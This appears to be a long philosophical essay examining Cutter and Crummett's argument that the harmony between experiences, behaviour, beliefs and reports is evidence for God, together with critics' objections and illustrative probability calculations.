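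The part of the reply that concerns belief does not need the identity theory. A dualist could say that Y reliably causes the belief and that the experience accompanying Y does nothing to justify it. Harold Langsam's *Consciousness, experience, and justification* (2002) objects that reliabilism appears simply to reject the idea that experiences can justify beliefs. A dualist who wants to avoid the puzzle may welcome that consequence, but it creates a problem in the lukewarm world. The people there have our brains and our surroundings, so if beliefs are functional states, their beliefs are as reliable as ours. A reliabilist has to say that they are fully justified in believing that a ball is red, although nothing has ever looked red, or any other way, to them.

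Cutter and Crummett test the theory with the opposite case, in which the experiences are normal but unreliable. They imagine a brain in a vat, or a soul deceived by a demon, that has had exactly your experiences all its life. It has no hands, and nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings are false. They think it is very plausible that this victim is still justified in believing that there are hand-shaped things at its side, and they conclude that experience's power to justify beliefs cannot come entirely from its connections with the outside world. The deception needs to be lifelong because a reliabilist could say that a brain removed from its skull last week still has justified beliefs, since its ways of forming beliefs worked well for years.

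Several theories of knowledge support this verdict. In *Consciousness and Knowledge*, Brogaard and Chudnoff defend phenomenal dogmatism, the view that a perceptual experience immediately justifies believing some of what it presents because of what the experience is like, though other evidence can defeat this justification. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, Declan Smithies argues for the more sweeping view that only mental states defined by what they are like can justify beliefs. His reason is that a state can justify a belief only if you are always in a position to know whether you are in it, and only states of this kind meet that condition. If Smithies is right, you and the victim in the vat have exactly the same justification, because you share all the states that could provide any.

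Smithies's argument will not persuade a reliabilist, who has no reason to accept its first premise. On reliabilism, people's beliefs can be justified even when they cannot tell from the inside whether their eyes are working well. The judgement about the vat is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a theory, but reliabilists have two replies. They can say that the victim is blameless, because it has done as well with its evidence as anyone could, but that blameless beliefs need not be justified. Or they can count a process as reliable if it works well in our world, even when somebody uses it in a vat. The victim's beliefs are then justified by the reliability of the process that produced them.

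Fixing the standard by our own world has the same drawback here as in the case of pain. If the laws of the lukewarm world had been the actual ones, feeling lukewarm would have been as good a basis for believing in a red ball as seeing one is now. Reliabilists can accept this, since they never thought that the experience itself justified the belief, but many other people will find it absurd. Hill might advise against trusting that reaction too far, since he warns that everyday concepts, particularly those we apply to the mind, often correspond only loosely to the real kinds that science discovers. But while perception may be a kind that science could discover, it is not clear that justification is. If it is not, judgements about cases are most of the evidence we have about justification.

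Reliabilists who separate blamelessness from justification still concede enough to raise the puzzle. You and the victim differ in something important, since you know that you have hands and the victim has none. So the example cannot show that reliability is irrelevant to how good a belief is. But it makes it plausible that your belief and the victim's share something good that depends only on experience, which we could call reasonableness. In the lukewarm world, people would have reliable beliefs that were not reasonable in this sense, and reliabilists have not explained why the actual laws give us beliefs that are both.

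The case for epistemic harmony is weaker than the case for hedonic harmony. It is much easier to doubt that a brain in a vat has justified beliefs than to doubt that an hour of agony would be bad for a mind without a body. Langsam wrote in 2002 that reliabilism and coherentism were perhaps the most popular theories of justification. Neither seems to give experience a justifying role of its own, and coherentism holds that only other beliefs can justify a belief. So there may be no normative match here to explain. Even if there is none, the pairing of experiences in which things look round with hand movements suited to grasping round things would remain. Saad thinks an argument could start from pairings like this, but he finds them less striking if no reasons are involved.

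Uncertainty about reliabilism weakens the evidence for a designer less than one might expect. Suppose that if experiences justify beliefs by their nature, this bare pairing is fifty times as probable with God as without, the same illustrative figure as for pain. Suppose also that if reliabilism is true, the pairing is equally probable with or without God. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of reliabilism, whether they assume that God exists or that he doesn't, should then use a likelihood ratio of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.7. At 95 per cent confidence the ratio is still about 3.5. So a reader who only leans towards reliabilism cannot ignore epistemic harmony.

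## What we say about our own experience

Many of the objections to the cases of pain and perception do not work against semantic harmony, the fit between people's experiences and what they say about them. Whether what people say is true only by luck does not depend on what justifies a belief or what makes pain bad. The apparent luck is easiest to see in what people say when consciousness puzzles them.

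### Why people say that consciousness is puzzling

Chalmers contrasts the hard problem with problems he calls easy, such as explaining how people learn, remember and talk. Scientists have not finished solving these either, but they know that a solution would identify a mechanism in the brain that does the job. Explaining why people talk about consciousness is one of the easy problems. When a student says "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", nerves make her vocal cords move, and a complete account of her nervous system should explain why she said it. Chalmers calls the task of explaining such remarks, and the dispositions behind them, the meta-problem of consciousness.

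David Chalmers separates everyday reports of experience, such as "I am feeling pain now", from "problem reports". These include the claims that physical processes leave experience unexplained, that a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing, and that one person might experience red where another experiences green. He thinks the most promising explanation of problem reports is that the brain contains a simplified model of its own activity. When someone looks at a tomato, the model leaves out the details of visual processing and represents the person as directly aware of a simple quality, redness. A creature with such a model would probably say that redness was hard to fit into physics. This explanation refers to the model and to what the creature says, but not to experience.

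Now suppose that dualism is true, so the student is right to doubt that consciousness is physical. Given causal closure, the mechanism in her brain would have produced the same words even if she had had no experiences, and those words would have been false. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ridiculed this combination of views. Yudkowsky wrote that, on Chalmers's theory, the physical Chalmers types papers on consciousness that "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle".

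Chalmers turns this discomfort into an argument. Its first premise is that what people are inclined to say about consciousness can be explained independently of consciousness. If so, what they are inclined to say could be correct only by coincidence. The next premise is that there is no such coincidence, and it follows that what they are inclined to say is not correct. This is one of the main arguments for illusionism, the view that experience seems to exist but does not.

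Chalmers replies that much depends on what "independent" means. Someone could explain in terms of neurons why a diner believes there is a table in front of him, without mentioning tables, and the diner might have had the same belief with no table there. But tables cause beliefs about tables, so nobody concludes that those beliefs are true by coincidence. We can likewise leave consciousness out when explaining our beliefs about it, without implying that they are true by coincidence, provided that consciousness helps cause them. Chalmers is therefore drawn to views on which it does. An epiphenomenalist can appeal only to the psychophysical laws, and Chalmers thinks it would be a matter of luck if those laws made our beliefs about consciousness true.

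Physicalists can answer this argument more easily. David Papineau points out in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept that consciousness exists but think people are wrong to believe it is non-physical. On this view, the belief is a common mistake whose causes psychologists can investigate, so there is no true belief to explain. Cutter and Crummett concede that physicalists will reject this one case of semantic harmony, so the student's remark is evidence only for people who already lean towards dualism.

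### Ordinary reports and the two text machines

Other reports, such as that red looks more like orange than like green, do not depend on any theory of what consciousness is made of. Cutter and Crummett add three kinds of judgement that many people make on reflection. Someone looking at a red ball may judge that her experience essentially acquaints her with redness and roundness. Someone enjoying music may judge that the enjoyment is good in itself. Someone who sees a cube may judge that the experience by its nature justifies believing that a cube is there.

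These judgements are not equally secure. A sensible person might reject the philosophical claim about acquaintance, and the claims about goodness and justification are subject to the disputes over attitudinal theories and reliabilism. But hardly anybody would deny the comparison of colours. Physicalists can accept it, and so can people who deny that there are reasons or values.

An obvious explanation for why the comparison is true is that the experience and the report have a common cause. A state of the visual system produces both the words and, through the psychophysical laws, the reddish experience. Cutter and Crummett accept that there is a common cause, but use two imaginary machines to argue that it explains too little.

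Suppose there are two machines that print words and make sounds. The first crunches just before it prints "HIGH", buzzes softly before "LOUD", hums before "RISING", and so on for many other pairs. Each word always comes with the same sound, and a single component that triggers both would explain why. The second machine makes a high-pitched noise before it prints "HIGH", a loud noise before "LOUD", a rising tone before "RISING", and so on for many other pairs. A single component may trigger both outputs here too, but that doesn't explain why the words describe the sounds, since a single component could equally well have linked "HIGH" with a crunch.

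Three sounds and three words can be matched one to one in six ways. A common cause is compatible with all six, but only one gives every sound its correct description. With ten sounds and ten words, there are more than three and a half million ways.

Cutter and Crummett compare their point with a debate about moral knowledge. Some philosophers, including David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg, have argued that evolution could have given people true moral beliefs without responding to moral facts. If evolution made us think that whatever helps us survive is good, and such things usually are good, then many of our moral beliefs are likely to be true, though critics dispute the second assumption. By contrast, the mere fact that the machine's words and sounds have a common cause does not make the words any more likely to fit the sounds.

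The sounds could influence the words, as interactionists think experiences influence speech, without making the words any more accurate. For example, higher notes might push the second machine towards words near the end of the alphabet, or louder noises might make it print longer words.

However, the comparison supports Cutter and Crummett only if words for experiences get their meaning from something other than the experiences that regularly go with them. "HIGH" is an English word that had its meaning before anybody built the machine. If a visitor had to learn the first machine's vocabulary by listening to it, she would conclude that "HIGH" was its word for a crunching sound. With that meaning, the first machine would describe its sounds as accurately as the second.

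### What the words would mean

For some words this condition seems to fail. Imagine a world physically just like ours whose inhabitants see the spectrum inverted, so that a ripe tomato gives them the experience we would call greenish. A man there looks at a tomato and says "I am having a reddish experience". He learned the word "reddish" from tomatoes and fire engines, which have always given him this experience, so plausibly the word refers to the greenish experience when he uses it, and he is telling the truth. Cutter and Crummett accept this, and they say we are not lucky to have escaped inversion.

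They argue that the same defence doesn't work for reports of similarity, and their argument depends on which laws one imagines. A thorough inversion of red and green would also turn orange, a reddish yellow, into a yellowish green. This would preserve all the similarities, so the inverted man would still be right that his tomato experience was more like his orange experience than like his leaf experience. His report would be false only if the laws scrambled the colours.

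| Psychophysical laws | Tomato | Orange | Leaf | "My experience of the tomato is reddish" | "It is more like my experience of the orange than of the leaf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | red | orange | green | True | True |
| Red and green inverted throughout | green | yellowish green | red | True, if "reddish" names what tomatoes produce | True |
| Only orange and green exchanged | red | green | orange | True | False |
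| The same buzzing noise for everything | buzz | buzz | buzz | True on the same reading, but "greenish" would be true as well | False |

In one of Cutter and Crummett's own examples, the laws exchange reddish and orangeish experiences. If only those two changed places, the report in the last column would still be true, since orange is also more like red than like green. Other reports would become false, such as the report that an orange is closer in colour to a lemon than a tomato is. Their other example, in which every physical state comes with the same buzzing noise, is clearer because any report that some experiences are more alike than others would be false.

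Reports about structure and value seem to go wrong in a similar way. If a red ball produced only a ringing in the ears, people would be wrong to say that the experience acquainted them with roundness. If burns produced pleasure, people would still say that the feeling was bad in itself, and they would apparently be wrong. But a critic who thinks that the feeling is bad because people dislike it will say that they are right, so reports of value add little to the argument beyond what hedonic harmony already provides.

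In the critique on Naturalism Next, Lawal argues that the defence works for similarity too. He draws on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ. Most philosophers think that what a person means, or even thinks, can depend in this way on her surroundings. In a 2020 survey, 58 per cent accepted or leaned towards this view about the contents of thoughts, and 26 per cent favoured the opposite view. Lawal suggests that a judgement about an experience may likewise depend on the experience it is about, so that nobody in a world without reddish experiences could judge, even falsely, that they were having one. He thinks that judgements of similarity disappear in the same way, and that the word "similarity"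 might also have a different meaning.

Adelstein replied that people in such a world could still *say* that they were having a reddish experience. In the follow-up with Montesinos, Lawal answers that making the same sounds is not the same as making the same report. He is right, because the dispute is about what the sounds would mean. Adelstein also argued that in most worlds without harmony people would have no beliefs about their mental states, perhaps because all they ever experienced was the taste of Cheetos. Lawal objects that this is a different argument, since Cutter and Crummett hold the judgements fixed and vary only whether they are true. It is different, but not obviously worse, because if people in the buzzing world cannot even think about how colour experiences compare, it is remarkable that we can.

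There is also reason to doubt Lawal's claim about the word "similarity". Somebody on Twin Earth who says that one glass holds more water than another refers to a different liquid, but she means the same as we do by "more". People in the buzzing world probably also mean the same as we do by "similar", because they use it to compare the lengths of sticks and the shapes of leaves, and their sticks and leaves are just like ours.

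A critic could do better by reinterpreting the other half of the sentence. Perhaps when these people talk about "my experience of the tomato", they refer to whatever regularly prompts them to use the phrase, which is a brain state. Their report would then be true, since the brain states for tomatoes and oranges are presumably more alike than those for tomatoes and leaves. But on this theory of meaning, people would speak truly about their "experiences" even if they had none. If the theory applies to these people, it should also apply to us, and our own words for experience would refer to brain states, which physicalists would welcome but dualists could hardly accept.

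### Liars, mistakes and scepticism

In the same critique on Naturalism Next, Lucas Collier and Montesinos approach the question of interpretation from another angle. They adapt an argument from *Zombie Killer* (1996) by the cognitive scientist Nigel Thomas. Thomas asked how we should understand a zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing, when it says "I am conscious". Collier and Montesinos ask the same about a man, Fin, who says "I had a reddish experience" after looking at a tomato that gave him a greenish one. Fin is either telling the truth, lying or mistaken, and they think each answer is bad for Cutter and Crummett's argument.

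If Fin is telling the truth, his words must mean something different, so there is no disharmony. Cutter and Crummett already accept this about colour words. Collier and Montesinos add that Fin would behave differently, because he would say "greenish" on seeing a red tomato. But this contradicts their description of the case. If "reddish" is Fin's word for the experience that red tomatoes give him, he will say "reddish" when he sees one, as we do.

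Fin cannot be lying either, because a liar's brain works differently from a sincere speaker's, and Fin is physically the same as his counterpart in a harmonious world. The remaining possibility is that he is mistaken, but his case is the wrong one for testing that. A better test is a woman in the buzzing world who says that her experience of a tomato is more like her experience of an orange than her experience of a leaf. If the argument of the last section is right, she is mistaken.

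Collier and Montesinos think that this answer leads to scepticism. The mechanism that takes us from our experiences to our reports also works in her, and it produces the same reports whatever she feels. They borrow Thomas's comparison with a stuck fuel gauge that reads "full" whether or not there is petrol in the tank. If our reports are produced in the same way, we have no right to trust them. And if, as Cutter and Crummett say, the overwhelming majority of conceivable laws would produce disharmony, we should conclude that we are probably mistaken too. Then we cannot claim to know that our reports match our experiences, and the argument for God loses its evidence.

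Adelstein replied that what a person believes about her experience depends constitutively on the experience itself, not just on her brain, so the woman in the buzzing world does not form her beliefs as we do. The critics answer that she would be just as confident as we are, so it is unclear how we could tell that we are not in her position. They add that if a belief about redness has to contain redness, nobody can have a false belief of this kind, which makes semantic disharmony inconceivable after all.

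The second answer overlooks a distinction Chalmers draws between a person's dispositions to say things about consciousness, which a brain scientist could in principle explain completely, and her beliefs about it, which he thinks consciousness partly constitutes. Cutter and Crummett likewise use "judgement" in a functional sense. So the woman can share all our words and functional judgements, and these can be false, even if she lacks some of our beliefs. This assumes that beliefs are more than functional states, which many physicalists deny.

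The worry about confidence is harder to dismiss. Chalmers replies that direct acquaintance with consciousness justifies our beliefs about it, whatever causes them. Pautz doubts that acquaintance could make anyone certain. If people were acquainted with the redness of tomatoes themselves, and then heard strong but misleading arguments that colours are an illusion, they ought to become less confident despite their acquaintance. But Cutter and Crummett need only that it is reasonable, not certain, that a tomato looks more like an orange than like a leaf. Two people can also be equally confident without having equally good evidence. If the way things look is itself part of a person's evidence, we have evidence that the woman lacks.

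That reply will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that all evidence about one's own mind comes through the same fallible mechanism, and who will therefore see the sceptical argument as a real problem with imagining disharmonious worlds. It may be better to treat it as a problem for dualism combined with causal closure, since it arises as soon as one allows that a brain could produce the same reports in two worlds, with all of them true in one and false in the other.

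### When a match is not lucky

Pautz's silicon creatures raise a different doubt, about whether the truth of our reports needs explaining at all. Pautz used them to argue against Chalmers's claim that there is luck whenever the brain's computations could have occurred without consciousness.

If experiences are carbon-based brain states, the silicon creatures have only what Pautz calls "ersatz-experiences", which are related to ours roughly as the liquid on Twin Earth is related to water. When one of them says "I'm having an orange after-image", she is talking about her own silicon state, and her report is true and justified. Pautz does not think the fact that our own reports go with genuine experiences is remarkable in the way that a monkey typing "All the world's a stage" would be.

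The example succeeds against Chalmers's general claim but does less to undermine the reports of similarity. It assumes that experiences are nothing over and above brain states, and that what the other creatures have is just as good. A dualist would reject both assumptions in the buzzing world. A woman who hears the same buzz whatever she looks at has no substitute for seeing colours, at least if her brain states are not themselves experiences.

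Pautz puts the luck entirely in the reasons that experiences provide, so on his account a person who denies that there are reasons has nothing to explain. The second text machine suggests otherwise, since a visitor would want to know how it came to print the right words even though reasons play no part in the example. Pautz could answer that the visitor is impressed only because the words have fixed meanings in English. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the meaning of our reports is independent of our experiences. Very little of the meaning of "reddish" may be independent of them, but a good deal of the meaning of "more like" seems to be.

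Even if the match in reports of similarity is real, it may have a modest explanation. Chalmers suggests that someone who thinks consciousness has no effects might look for a deep principle that links brain states with experiences and makes true reports more than a coincidence. One candidate is the function in Pautz's version of the laws, which he takes to be systematic and to work on brain states arranged by similarity. If the function preserves similarity, similar brain states always come with similar experiences. Reports of similarity also depend on how alike the brain states are, so they would be true. A single law would be enough, and it would not have to involve speech or truth. It would not explain why pain goes with avoidance, or why round things look round, since the law from the last section that paired shapes with musical notes also preserved similarity. This account would also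 leave open why the law holds when, as Cutter and Crummett point out, a law that gave every physical state the same buzzing noise would be simpler.

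## The argument for a designer

A law that gave every physical state the same buzzing noise would have spoiled people's reports of similarity and left them without pain, pleasure or sight. Cutter and Crummett base their argument for God on the great number of conceivable laws that would have done something as bad. They circulated the argument as a preprint for at least two years before Zimmerman and Buchak (2025) included it in the eleventh volume of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Religion*, published in hardback in April 2025.

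### From harmony to God

Cutter and Crummett begin by claiming that the overwhelming majority of conceivable psychophysical laws would have produced disharmony. "Majority" is hard to define here, since there may be infinitely many laws and no agreed way to measure them, so it helps that they add a claim about simplicity. Before looking at any evidence, most people would consider a simple law more probable than a complicated one, and the simplest laws seem to be disharmonious. The buzzing law is one example. Another links experience directly to the smallest particles in the brain, as one might expect, since the other fundamental laws seem to work at that level. A person's experience would then mirror the movements of those particles, and Cutter and Crummett think it would be chaos. Dualists have to suppose instead that the basic laws pick out large-scale patterns, such as the firing of many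 nerve cells. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart complained in 1959 that such laws have a peculiar "smell".

The simplicity claim is less convincing for reports of similarity, because the similarity-preserving law from the last section is also simple and would make most of those reports true.

The next premise is that harmony is valuable. Cutter and Crummett call life under the laws that swap pleasure and pain "a pathetic farce". Harmony lets creatures respond sensibly to what they see, act on their desires, and know something about their own minds. A good God would therefore have a reason to choose laws that produce it.

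The premise's appeal to agency fits poorly with the assumptions that make harmony look luckiest. If the physical world is causally closed and pain has no effects, the cook's movement makes sense given her pain, but her pain does not cause it. That is a thin kind of agency, and a God who valued agency would presumably have let experiences have effects. But the premise does not depend on agency alone, since a world in which people are in agony all day while smiling is worse than ours even if experiences have no effects in either world.

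Since a good God would have a reason to produce harmony and blind laws would not favour it, Cutter and Crummett conclude that it is far more probable on theism:

P(harmony | theism) ≫ P(harmony | naturalistic atheism)

The sign ≫ means "is much greater than". For simplicity, they treat these two hypotheses as the only ones, though they admit there are others.

### The numbers

Cutter and Crummett illustrate the argument with artificial figures. Suppose harmony is 50 times as probable on theism as on atheism, and someone who has not yet considered harmony thinks atheism is ten times as probable as theism. Her prior odds on theism are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 50 gives posterior odds of 5 to 1, which raises the probability of theism to about 83 per cent.

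The same evidence leaves theism very improbable for somebody who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Her posterior odds are 50 to 1,000,000, or 1 to 20,000, which is a probability of about 0.005 per cent. She would need a likelihood ratio of a million to reach even odds.

| Prior odds on theism | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 10,000 | Likelihood ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
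| 1 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1% | 50% |

Cutter and Crummett call 50 a very conservative estimate and think the true ratio is probably orders of magnitude higher. But since no probability exceeds one, a ratio above 50 requires that harmony have a probability below 2 per cent on naturalistic atheism. Suppose a philosopher thinks that, if there is no God, there is a 2 per cent chance that some theory on which reasoning alone guarantees harmony is true. One such theory says that pain is by definition whatever state makes creatures recoil. For her, harmony without God has a probability of at least 2 per cent, however improbable it is on every other theory, so her ratio cannot exceed 50. Cutter and Crummett assume from the start that such theories are false. For readers less sure of that, 50 is a generous figure.

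### A message in the stars

Harmony can be evidence for God even if God was unlikely to make a harmonious world. Cutter and Crummett illustrate this with the night sky. The actual arrangement of the stars is extremely improbable if there is no God. It is equally improbable if there is one, because we have no reason to think that God would prefer it, so it is evidence for neither view. Suppose instead that the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega". Cutter and Crummett think it would be unreasonable to give this a probability above 1 in 10,000 if God exists, but its probability without God would be many orders of magnitude lower. If we take the two probabilities to be 1 in 10,000 and, for illustration, 1 in 10³⁰, the likelihood ratio is 10²⁶, and almost anyone who saw the message should become a theist.

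Harmony can be evidence for God even if God was unlikely to produce it. Suppose the probability that he would produce it is only 1 in 1,000, because he might have created nothing, or only angels. If the probability of harmony without God is 1 in 50,000, harmony is still 50 times as likely if God exists.

This modesty is safer with the stars than with harmony, because everyone agrees that stars almost never spell out sentences by chance, whereas both figures for harmony are guesses. The argument is also weaker than before for the philosopher with the 2 per cent doubt. Suppose she gives the theory that guarantees harmony a 2 per cent chance whether or not God exists. Her probability for harmony is then about 2.1 per cent with God and 2.0 per cent without, and the ratio falls to roughly 1.05. Harmony would mainly raise her confidence in that theory. For someone in her position, the strength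 of the argument depends heavily on whether God would be fairly likely to produce harmony.

### Gods made to fit the evidence

We can always imagine a designer who wanted exactly what we find. Cutter and Crummett call the actual arrangement of the stars S, and they define S-theism as the hypothesis that there is a God whose favourite arrangement is S. S-theism predicts the night sky far better than its denial does, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is enormous. It would still be foolish to believe it, because there is an equally plausible god for every other arrangement. The available probability has to be divided among all these hypotheses, as it was among the hypotheses about the rigged coin.

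Pautz suspects that the hypothesis of a harmony-loving God is of the same sort. In a manuscript that Cutter and Crummett quote, he asks why we should not believe in a cheese-loving God, since there is so much cheese on earth, or in a suffering-loving God, since there is so much suffering. He adds that the prior probability of a harmony-loving God may be extremely low.

Cutter and Crummett begin their reply by appealing to simplicity. According to theism, reality depends on one mind that has a few natural properties, such as power and knowledge, to the highest degree. This is specific in that it rules out a God who knows everything except the 837,843,426th digit of pi. But physicists who accept a universal law also rule out countless rivals, such as a law that stops holding at one second past noon tomorrow. These rivals fit past observations equally well. Physicists ignore them because their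 exceptions are arbitrary, and Cutter and Crummett think it is reasonable to treat arbitrary gaps in God's knowledge the same way.

Simplicity is little guide to what God would want, so defenders of the design argument need another reason to reject a God who cares only about cheese. An all-knowing being knows what reasons it has, and an agent presumably acts on what it takes its reasons to be. Everyone, including God, has a reason to produce valuable things. So God would be motivated to produce them, and no similar argument supports the cheese-loving God.

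People often fail to do what they know they have reason to do because they are tired or tempted, and perhaps an all-powerful being would be neither. The assumption that everyone has a reason to produce what is valuable is easier to doubt. Some philosophers think an agent's reasons depend on what the agent wants. On their view, a cheese-loving God has every reason to make cheese and possibly no reason to make anything else. Cutter and Crummett can answer that this view might be false, and that a fair chance of its being false is enough to keep the good God much more probable than the cheese-loving one. The hypothesis of a cheese-loving God also fits the evidence badly, since an all-powerful being who wanted to make cheese would surely have made more of it.

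The suffering-loving God is a stronger rival. Perfect malice seems about as simple as perfect goodness, and the philosopher Stephen Law argued in 2010 that theists have trouble explaining why belief in a good God is more reasonable than belief in an evil one. Cutter and Crummett mostly refer readers to other people's answers. Their argument about reasons does apply, because a being that acts on its reasons would not pursue suffering if suffering is bad. Hedonic harmony also counts against this god. If the laws had swapped pleasure and pain, people would have sought out pain all their lives, which a lover of suffering should prefer to the laws we have. But such a god might enjoy watching creatures struggle to escape what hurts them, so harmony does not rule him out. The amount of suffering in the world also has to be counted in his favor.

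### Whether anyone can say what God would do

Some philosophers doubt that we can say anything useful about what a creator would choose. They have mostly raised this doubt against the argument that the constants of physics fall in the narrow range that permits life because somebody chose them. Donahue (2024), in the *Religious Studies* article *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, identifies two reasons for the doubt. First, a mind that existed before the universe might be so unlike ours that, for all we know, it would most like a universe with a single iron atom. Second, we have no idea what fraction of the universes an all-powerful being could make contain physical life, and so no idea how probable such a universe is if God exists.

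Several defenders of the argument reply that these reasons prove too much. If we knew nothing about a creator's preferences, then finding the opening of the Gospel of John on every molecule would be no evidence for God, which is absurd. Donahue accepts this reply but notes that it only shows we can sometimes make reasonable guesses about God. Defenders still need a reason to think that God would be at all likely to make a universe with life, or one with harmony.

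He rejects two short cuts. John Hawthorne and Yoav Isaacs say that the probability of the right constants by chance, which they put at 1 in 10¹²⁰, is so tiny that the probability with God must be greater. Donahue answers with a lottery. It is very improbable that he will win by chance, but he has no reason to think that God wants him in particular to win, so his winning is no more probable if God exists. The other short cut is to make God's intention part of the hypothesis, as a detective supposes that Smith murdered Charles rather than that Smith did something or other. Applied to harmony, the hypothesis would be that there is a God who wants harmony. This makes the evidence certain, but the prior probability of the hypothesis is a product:

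P(God exists and wants harmony) = P(God exists) × P(God wants harmony | God exists)

Someone who has no idea what God would want still cannot estimate the second factor, and so cannot estimate the hypothesis's prior probability.

The reason Donahue accepts comes from Michael Rota and appeals to value. If we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something and no comparable reason to do anything else, we should give some real probability to the agent doing it. Conscious life has great value, while a universe of three iron atoms has hardly any. The argument applies fairly well to harmony. A designer would have an obvious reason to make burns hurt creatures that recoil from them, but it is hard to see a reason to make every experience a buzz.

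But Donahue's argument can withstand much stronger doubts about value than Cutter and Crummett's can. He adopts, for the sake of argument, an estimate by the cosmologist Luke Barnes that the constants had a 1 in 10¹³⁶ chance of permitting life without a designer. Even if there is only a one in a billion chance that anything is objectively valuable, and a one in a billion chance that a designer would act on this value, the product is 1 in 10¹⁸, vastly greater than Barnes's figure. Nobody has a figure like Barnes's for harmony, and probabilities this low would eliminate the support that a likelihood ratio of 50 provides. As with error theory, doubts about value don't change the ratio if the hypothesis is a perfectly good God. But if the hypothesis is only that some powerful mind made the laws, they reduce the ratio, and harmony is poor evidence for a designer whose character is unknown.

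Neil Sinhababu argued that God could have chosen psychophysical laws that gave minds to electrons, so that two of them could fall in love, in which case God would not have needed brains or finely adjusted constants. Donahue avoids this difficulty by taking the psychophysical laws for granted and asking only how probable the constants are given those laws. He compares the laws to the exact spot where a detective finds the suspect's fingerprint on a gun. Nobody could have predicted the spot, but it is equally unexpected whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so it makes no difference to the case.

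Cutter and Crummett cannot take the laws for granted, because the laws are their evidence. Donahue notes that if they are right, the laws are more probable on theism and should count in its favour alongside the constants. Cutter and Crummett could, however, assume that experiences go with brains like ours and not with electrons, and ask only which experiences go with which brain states. Sinhababu's question would then no longer arise, nor would the question of why God would want creatures with bodies.

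The remaining question is whether a good God would prefer harmony to every alternative. The critics at Naturalism Next describe some attractive alternatives. The laws might have given us entirely different colours that served us just as well, or given everybody the experience of living the best life imaginable, as in a dream. They conclude that theism does not predict our laws in particular. The colours example does not weaken the argument, because people with different colours would also have harmony, which is all that Cutter and Crummett claim to explain. The dream is a stronger objection. People in it would be blissfully happy while their bodies went on working and quarrelling in a world they never saw, and a God who cared only about pleasure would choose it. So the likelihood of harmony on theism depends on whether seeing the real world and responding to it is better than enjoying a pleasant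 illusion. Many people think it is, and those who disagree should use a lower likelihood ratio.

Neil Manson has also asked why a perfect God would create anyone. If God is infinitely valuable, adding creatures does not increase the total value. Donahue answers that God might create people for their own sake, so that they can be happy, rather than to increase the total. This answer suits harmony rather well, because harmony benefits the creatures.

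### The harmony of God's own mind

The last objection in the critique on Naturalism Next, which Benjamin (writing as Truth Teller) calls the revenge problem, applies the argument to God's own mind. Whatever God wills is supposed to happen, and whatever God believes is supposed to be true. But one can conceive of a God who tries to create a frog and knocks over a row of dominoes instead. If it is astonishing that human experiences fit human behaviour, Benjamin argues, it should be at least as astonishing that God's will and beliefs fit the world.

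The objection is about prior probability. In the follow-up with Montesinos, Benjamin grants that harmony may be evidence for God and compares it to Fred's winning the lottery. Fred's win is much more probable if aliens rigged the draw in his favour, so it is evidence that they did, but nobody should believe it. With invented figures, if Fred had one chance in ten million in a fair draw and the prior odds on helpful aliens were one in a trillion, the posterior odds would still be 1 to 100,000. If the revenge problem is real, theism's prior probability is likewise too low for harmony to justify believing it.

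Theists often say that God's nature is necessary, so there could not have been a God whose will misfired. Benjamin is right to set this aside, because a necessary truth can still have a low epistemic probability, as Cutter and Crummett themselves argue against physicalists.

According to Naturalism Next, Cutter and Crummett favour a reply that appeals to simplicity. An all-powerful being can do whatever it wills, and an all-knowing being has only true beliefs, so the harmony of God's mind follows from a short description. Benjamin objects that this gets the order of explanation backwards. A dog is good because it is friendly and does not bite, so its goodness cannot explain its friendliness. Likewise, God is perfect or all-powerful because his will is effective in each case, so his perfection cannot explain why it is effective.

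Even if Benjamin is right about what explains what in God, it does not follow that theism is improbable. One hypothesis can entail a second without explaining it, and the second is then at least as probable as the first. Some philosophers think that a law of nature is just a pattern in particular events, and that the events explain the law. They can still think it quite probable, before checking, that all electrons have the same charge, although this entails a fact about each of an enormous number of electrons. So if it is fairly probable that there is a being of unlimited power, it is at least as probable that there is a being that always brings about what it wills.

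Benjamin also denies that the description is really short, since one could replace "God can do anything" with an endless list of things God can do. And he argues that God's harmonious mind could be a million times as probable as any particular rival and still be very improbable, because there are probably infinitely many rivals. This does not follow. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one, so the probabilities have to shrink. If the simplest has a probability of one half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, the simplest is as probable as all its rivals combined, although it is only twice as probable as the next. A universal law of physics also has infinitely many rivals with arbitrary exceptions. If their number alone made it improbable, no physicist could reasonably believe any such law.

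Another reply is that God, as some classical theists hold, is not a mind in the human sense and has knowledge and will only by analogy. Benjamin argues that this avoids the objection but seriously weakens the design argument, which appeals to an agent who sees that harmony is good and acts accordingly. Without such an agent, it is unclear what advantage theism has over the view that the universe simply tends towards what is good.

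Adelstein replied more modestly that some reasonable theories of probability make theism simple, and that we should give those theories some weight. Benjamin answered in the follow-up that we need to choose a theory before we can assign any prior probability. But a person who is unsure which theory is right can average over them. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which theism has a prior probability of 10 per cent, and thinks it has a prior probability of zero on every other theory. Her prior probability for theism is then 1 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise it to about 34 per cent.

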